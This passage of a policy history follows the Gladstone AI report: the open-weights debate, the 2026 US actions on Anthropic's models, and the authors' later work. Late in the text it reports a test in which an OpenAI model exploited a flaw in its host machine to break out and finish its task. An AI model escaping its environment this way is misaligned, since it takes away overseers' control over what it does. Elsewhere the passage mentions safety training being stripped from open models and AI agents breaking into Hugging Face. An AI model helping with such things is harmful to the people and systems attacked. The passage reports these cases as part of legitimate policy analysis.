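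The Gladstone AI report proposed letting the agency adjust the limit on computing power. That is sensible, but to keep up with better algorithms the agency would have to keep lowering the limit, forbidding training runs that had been legal the year before. It is hard to imagine a regulator doing this repeatedly.

### The case for restricting open weights

Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, told Time that open source was "overall massively positive for the world", and told VentureBeat that being able to experiment with open models had safety benefits. But he argued that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply adapt it for attacks, and that the developer cannot take the model back afterward. He thought these risks come to outweigh the benefits as models become more capable. He said nobody knew how to determine how dangerous someone could make an open model, and he wanted controls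 in place until researchers could work that out.

The claim that safeguards are cheap to remove has good support. Time links it to an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2 70B with one graphics chip and less than $200. Stability AI acknowledged that open models pose "unique challenges" for preventing misuse, but pointed to other defenses: developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, companies that host a model can block harmful requests, and the law can punish offenders. Filtering the data helps because teaching a model something new is harder than stopping it from refusing. A host's filters cannot stop people who run the model on their own computers.

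Hardly anyone disputes that releasing a model's weights is permanent. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from a large part of the tech industry, opposes a ban but concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Khawam (2026) starts from the same fact in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Permanence makes it risky to wait for proof that a model is dangerous, since the proof may come only after the model is public. It is not a reason to ban harmless models, which nobody needs to take back.

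The main counterargument is that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning how much they add to the danger from closed models and older technology such as search engines. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, made this argument in 2023, before the Gladstone report appeared, and found the evidence for such an increase "quite limited". Stability AI made the same argument about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

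This is the right comparison to make, but the answer changes as models improve. Evidence that models in 2023 added little to what a search engine offers doesn't show that the more capable models the report warned about would also add little. Fortune (2024) reported that the White House concluded in July 2024 that there was no need for restrictions "right now", which left open whether more capable models would need them. The marginal risk of a release also depends on what is already public. Mowshowitz noted that a model is more likely to be safe to release if a clearly stronger one is already open. But if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look harmless by comparison while the total danger keeps growing.

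William Falcon, who runs the open-source AI company Lightning AI, wrote on X that closed-source AI was "more likely" to cause an extinction event, VentureBeat reported. He was answering a claim that Time had not made, since its warning was about advanced AI in general. Later incidents lend his view some support. The hackers who attacked 30 organizations in 2025 used Claude, a closed model, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were OpenAI's own. But this evidence is skewed toward closed models, because the most capable models are mostly closed and their makers can monitor how people use them and report what they find, while no company logs the misuse of an open model at home.

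Critics also worried about leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies. Brooks (2025), in *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source*, warns of "a new form of digital feudalism". This objection applies less to the Gladstone plan as a whole, because the Tier 4 ban would also have applied to OpenAI and Google. But restricting open weights while letting large training runs continue would strengthen those companies.

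Stability AI also argued that restrictions on publishing weights would face scrutiny under the First Amendment, citing *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about government controls on publishing encryption software. It is much less clear whether the courts would treat weights as speech, since they are billions of numbers that no person can read.

### Open models since 2024

Greg Allen, the policy expert Time consulted, sympathized with the concern about open models but asked whether a ban would just make the open-source community "move to Europe". Thierer (2024) made a similar case to the Commerce Department that month in *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments*, though his comment does not mention the Gladstone report and was not a reaction to it. He argued that the United States cannot set AI policy for the world and that rules binding only American developers could weaken the country. He noted that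 a lab funded by Abu Dhabi had overtaken Llama 2 with a larger open model in less than two months.

The most important competition has since come from China. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot now compete with the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic by offering cheaper models that customers can run themselves. This supports the broader objection that the United States could not stop open models by restricting its own companies. It does not show that a ban would have driven American developers abroad, since no ban was imposed.

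Stability AI's forecast has held up best. The company advised the Commerce Department to assume that open equivalents would quickly follow closed models. Open models had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models catching up "in only a few months". R Street's *Model Panic* puts GLM 5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. R Street is arguing for open source and does not name the test behind the one-point gap, which could well be wider on other tests.

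The Gladstone report's warnings about misuse look more reasonable than they did in 2024. According to R Street, within weeks of GLM 5.2's release, security researchers found that it performed close to leading American models on tests of finding software vulnerabilities, and hackers on Russian-language platforms discussed how to strip its safety controls. Two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, also used older open models to get results comparable to those of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had limited to a few organizations because of its hacking ability. R Street concludes that restricting a model does not contain its capabilities. The same evidence also suggests that open models can now do serious damage, which is the danger the Gladstone report warned about. Both conclusions seem right to some extent, so the danger has grown while a national ban has become less useful.

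The example thresholds look too low in hindsight. Anyone with enough hardware has been able to run Llama 3.1 405B since July 2024, and no known catastrophe has resulted. Mowshowitz's guess that publishing the weights of a mid-Tier 3 model such as GPT-3.5 would not be "that big a deal" now looks correct.

Much of the industry opposes a ban. OpenAI, Google and Falcon's Lightning AI signed the July 2026 letter. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign, but it also opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). That position still allows restrictions on particular models. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered approach instead of a choice between open and closed.

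Meyers (2026) was still asking in November, in *Where the Weight Lies*, what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. China may impose limits first. In July, Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in AI, and Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance them. R Street reports that Beijing appears to be considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. If it imposes them, the supply of powerful open models could shrink without an American ban.

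## What became of its recommendations in later policy

The most disputed proposals in the Gladstone report have not become US law. As of early December 2026, Congress has not created an AI licensing agency, and no federal statute forbids training a model above a compute threshold or publishing the weights of a powerful one. But the government has done things that few of the report's critics expected in 2024, such as forcing a company to withdraw its best models. Whether the report influenced these actions depends on how influence is defined.

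Three kinds of evidence could link the report to later policy. *Citation* in a policy document shows that somebody knew of the report. *Participation* by one of its authors, either in making a policy or in giving evidence to the people making it, shows that the author had a chance to persuade. *Resemblance* between a policy and the report's recommendations shows neither, because many people were proposing similar measures at the same time. Even shared wording can mislead. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's safeguards as a "defense in depth strategy", which is also the title of the Gladstone report, but security specialists had used the phrase for decades.

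### Traces in the documents of 2024

The report's most direct way to influence policy was through the State Department bureau that commissioned it. The department did not tell Time whether the bureau had added AI to its list of risks, so the report's effect on the one decision it was written to inform is unknown.

In one documented citation, Stability AI, which opposed the plan, mentioned it in a footnote to its comments to the Commerce Department as an example of what to avoid.

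Three other documents from 2024 might show the report's influence, but their contents show at most a resemblance. In April, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King published a framework for preventing extreme AI risks. It concentrated on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats and proposed federal oversight of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including a license before release. The framework is close to Gladstone's plan for addressing weaponization risks. But its 10²⁶ threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is a likelier source than Gladstone's much lower example thresholds.

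California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, a month before Gladstone published its report, so the original bill cannot have drawn on the published version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before China. This was nearly the opposite of the approach in the Gladstone report, which had treated a race to AGI as a cause of the danger.

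### Open weights

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that had asked for comments, gave the government's answer on open weights in July 2024. NTIA's *Recommendations* conclude that there was not enough evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. They advise the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and act when a model crosses one. Possible actions include licensing before release and a ban on publishing weights.

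NTIA and Gladstone both wanted the government to watch for warning signs, and both thought it poorly equipped to do so. NTIA also accepted that nobody can fully remove a capability from circulation once an open model has it. But they disagreed about whether to restrict open models in the meantime. Gladstone's Edouard Harris wanted controls in place until researchers could tell how dangerous an open model might become. NTIA argued that a ban would hinder that research, because researchers learn about the risks by studying the models.

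NTIA's policy depends on what it calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best during that time. If open models now catch up within months, officials have only months to notice a dangerous capability, agree that it is dangerous and write a rule. This is a weakness in NTIA's approach of waiting for evidence, although a ban that binds only American developers would not extend that time much either.

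In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule capped exports of AI chips to most countries and required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights. It resembled Gladstone's advice on keeping valuable models away from foreign powers but did not follow its advice on open release. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before most of its requirements were due to take effect.

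The federal government then moved from tolerating open models to promoting them. Frazier (2025), in *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?*, attributes the change to DeepSeek, whose success made members of Congress afraid that a Chinese open model would become the default around the world. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more open models and gave NTIA the job of encouraging their adoption. A year earlier, NTIA had left open the option of restricting them.

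The Action Plan still included measures that resemble the Gladstone report's calls for safety research and early warning. Frazier notes that its 90 recommendations include a defense research project on interpreting and controlling AI systems, government tests for national security risks, and monitoring of foreign models that could help people build weapons. Much of the AI safety community had also been requesting these measures, so it is impossible to trace them to one report.

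Restricting model weights, an idea that struck many people as outrageous in 2024, still isn't policy, but lawyers are now considering how it could be done legally. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

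### From reporting to approval

When the Gladstone report came out, the main federal policy on large training runs was a requirement to report them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had created that requirement, so the published report cannot have caused it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. For the next sixteen months, federal policy moved further from the licensing system that Gladstone wanted.

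Federal policy changed direction in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and on June 2 Trump signed an order on advanced AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified method for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and one clause states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing.

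Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power. As Khawam explains, it told Anthropic that the company needed a license to export its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

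Officials feared attackers could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

The government lifted the controls at the end of June. By then it had let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models for testing before release. At the government's request, OpenAI had limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. It got clearance for a broad launch in July.

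The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though no single one does. The government sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public gets access. Companies have also seen what can happen to a firm that resists. The center often criticizes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same view and calls the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

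An analysis on the legal site Just Security gave the order's disclaimer more weight, noting that a president cannot impose a licensing system without authority from an existing or new statute. It predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt. That is a sound reading of the order, but the Commerce Department could try to use its existing power under export control law, and Anthropic obeyed within hours instead of waiting for a court. OpenAI's case is harder to classify because it agreed to a request, though a request made two weeks after such an order carried some pressure.

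Even if this is licensing, it differs greatly from what Harris and colleagues designed. Their agency would have worked from a statute and written rules, and would have licensed training as well as release. The 2026 measures concern release, depend on measured hacking ability rather than training compute, and do not address loss of control. They are also largely secret. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, and Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

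Anthropic is closer to Gladstone on this point than the government is. The company wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Congress has begun to consider similar measures, and the Center for American Progress mentions two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. These resemble the Gladstone report's recommendation that Congress define emergency powers over dangerous AI.

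There is no sign that the Gladstone report caused the 2026 shift in policy. The June order does not cite the report. The Center for American Progress offers a simpler explanation, tracing the order to Mythos, a model whose hacking ability officials could see for themselves.

### Limits on capability and Allen's forecast

The proposal most similar to Gladstone's training ban has come from OpenAI, one of the companies the ban would have bound. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

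The Tier 4 ban in Gladstone's example scheme was a similar movable ceiling. But OpenAI's version is an agreement between companies, with no agency to enforce it and no criminal penalties. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also suggested basing it on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, instead of compute. This avoids one problem with compute thresholds, which don't register when a more efficient algorithm produces a better model with the same compute.

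Perplexity also has problems, as Jared Kaplan of Anthropic explained four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push labs toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. This training can make a model much better at acting in the world without making it better at predicting text, so a perplexity limit could leave out some of the capabilities that matter most for loss of control.

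No document links OpenAI's proposal to the Gladstone report, but the proposal shows that outsiders are no longer the only people suggesting a moving limit on capability. In July 2025, Frazier wrote that any notion of halting AI development was "definitively off the table". Sixteen months later, the head of OpenAI proposed conditions under which companies would have to stop.

Greg Allen's forecast that the government was very unlikely to outlaw large training runs has held up. He told Time that officials would probably keep their existing approach "absent some kind of exogenous shock". The first big change came from an election rather than a shock. Trump removed the reporting duty in 2025, which moved policy further from a ban. Mythos was later something like the shock Allen had in mind, and within two months the government began to intervene in releases, but it did not restrict training.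 Even the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 did not lead to a legal ban.

### What the authors did next

The Harris brothers stayed at Gladstone and published a second large study, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), in April 2025. Some people in Washington and Silicon Valley wanted a government-backed "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to give the United States a decisive advantage over China. The brothers examined what such a project would need to succeed, without supporting or opposing it. They concluded that China could steal or sabotage it if it started in existing data centers.

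Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a year of research by the Harris brothers, who visited a large company's data center with former special forces soldiers who specialized in cyberespionage. The brothers described one attack, with the details redacted, that could cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. China makes many of the replacement parts and could delay sending them. A former OpenAI researcher told the brothers about two security holes that could let someone steal models. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

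Outside reaction was friendlier than in 2024. Allen, who had been skeptical of the training ban, told Perrigo that Chinese intelligence services had a serious advantage over the American companies trying to keep them out. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed the brothers for The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, called the report "sobering", though he already admired Jeremie Harris's podcast. The plan to protect American AI from China was also easier to like than the earlier proposal to make training it illegal.

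The 2025 study retains the earlier concern about loss of control. It recommends methods of containing advanced AI and would let those responsible for containment block the development of more powerful systems if they judged the risk too high. As evidence, it cites a test in which an OpenAI model found a flaw in the machine it was running on and used that flaw to break out and finish its task.

The brothers say the full version circulated inside the White House before publication. The White House did not respond when Perrigo asked about this. Three months later, the AI Action Plan directed the government's standards institute to develop standards for high-security data centers. If the brothers are right about who read their study, this is the most plausible case of their later work influencing policy. But the only evidence is their own account and the similarity between the study and the plan,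 and others were also worried about data center security.

Mark Beall's super PAC missed its goal of getting AI safety legislation through Congress in 2024. In June 2025, as president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, he testified before a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The chairman introduced him as a co-founder of Gladstone (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Beall did not mention the 2024 report in his opening statement.

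He told the committee that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another, "humanity against time", to prepare for superintelligence before people lost control of it. He asked Congress for a classified program to test AI for "loss of control risk and weaponization risk", the two risk categories in the Gladstone report. He also wanted limited talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

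Beall's proposed remedies had changed more than his view of the problem. His opening statement called for American dominance "through deregulation and acceleration", a phrase repeated in his written testimony, Beall (2025). It did not ask for a training ban, a licensing agency or criminal penalties for publishing weights. He complained that the Chinese military could freely download American technology, which is an argument against open weights, though he did not draw that conclusion. Asked about state AI laws, he said he would ideally like federal guardrails that override them. He argued that modest rules now could prevent the kind of overreaction to an accident that he believed had happened with nuclear energy. Jeremie Harris had made a similar case to Time in 2024, when he worried that a catastrophe could shut down AI research for everybody.

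The chairman, John Moolenaar, also asked Beall about the Chip Security Act, which would require makers of advanced AI chips to track where the chips end up. Beall called such measures "absolutely instrumental". The bill resembles the Gladstone report's idea of on-chip monitoring, so Beall was publicly supporting something close to one of his own recommendations. But Moolenaar had introduced the bill before the hearing, and its purpose is somewhat different. It is meant to catch smuggling, whereas Gladstone wanted to detect large training runs.

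Beall clearly reached some of his audience. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda telling him that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence is among the largest existential threats. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke of a bill to make AGI safe, but he did so before Beall testified. A year later, Trump's June order set up classified testing of AI models, roughly as Beall had asked, but only for hacking ability. Jack Clark of Anthropic had also urged Congress, at the same hearing as Beall, to fund government testing of AI for national security risks.
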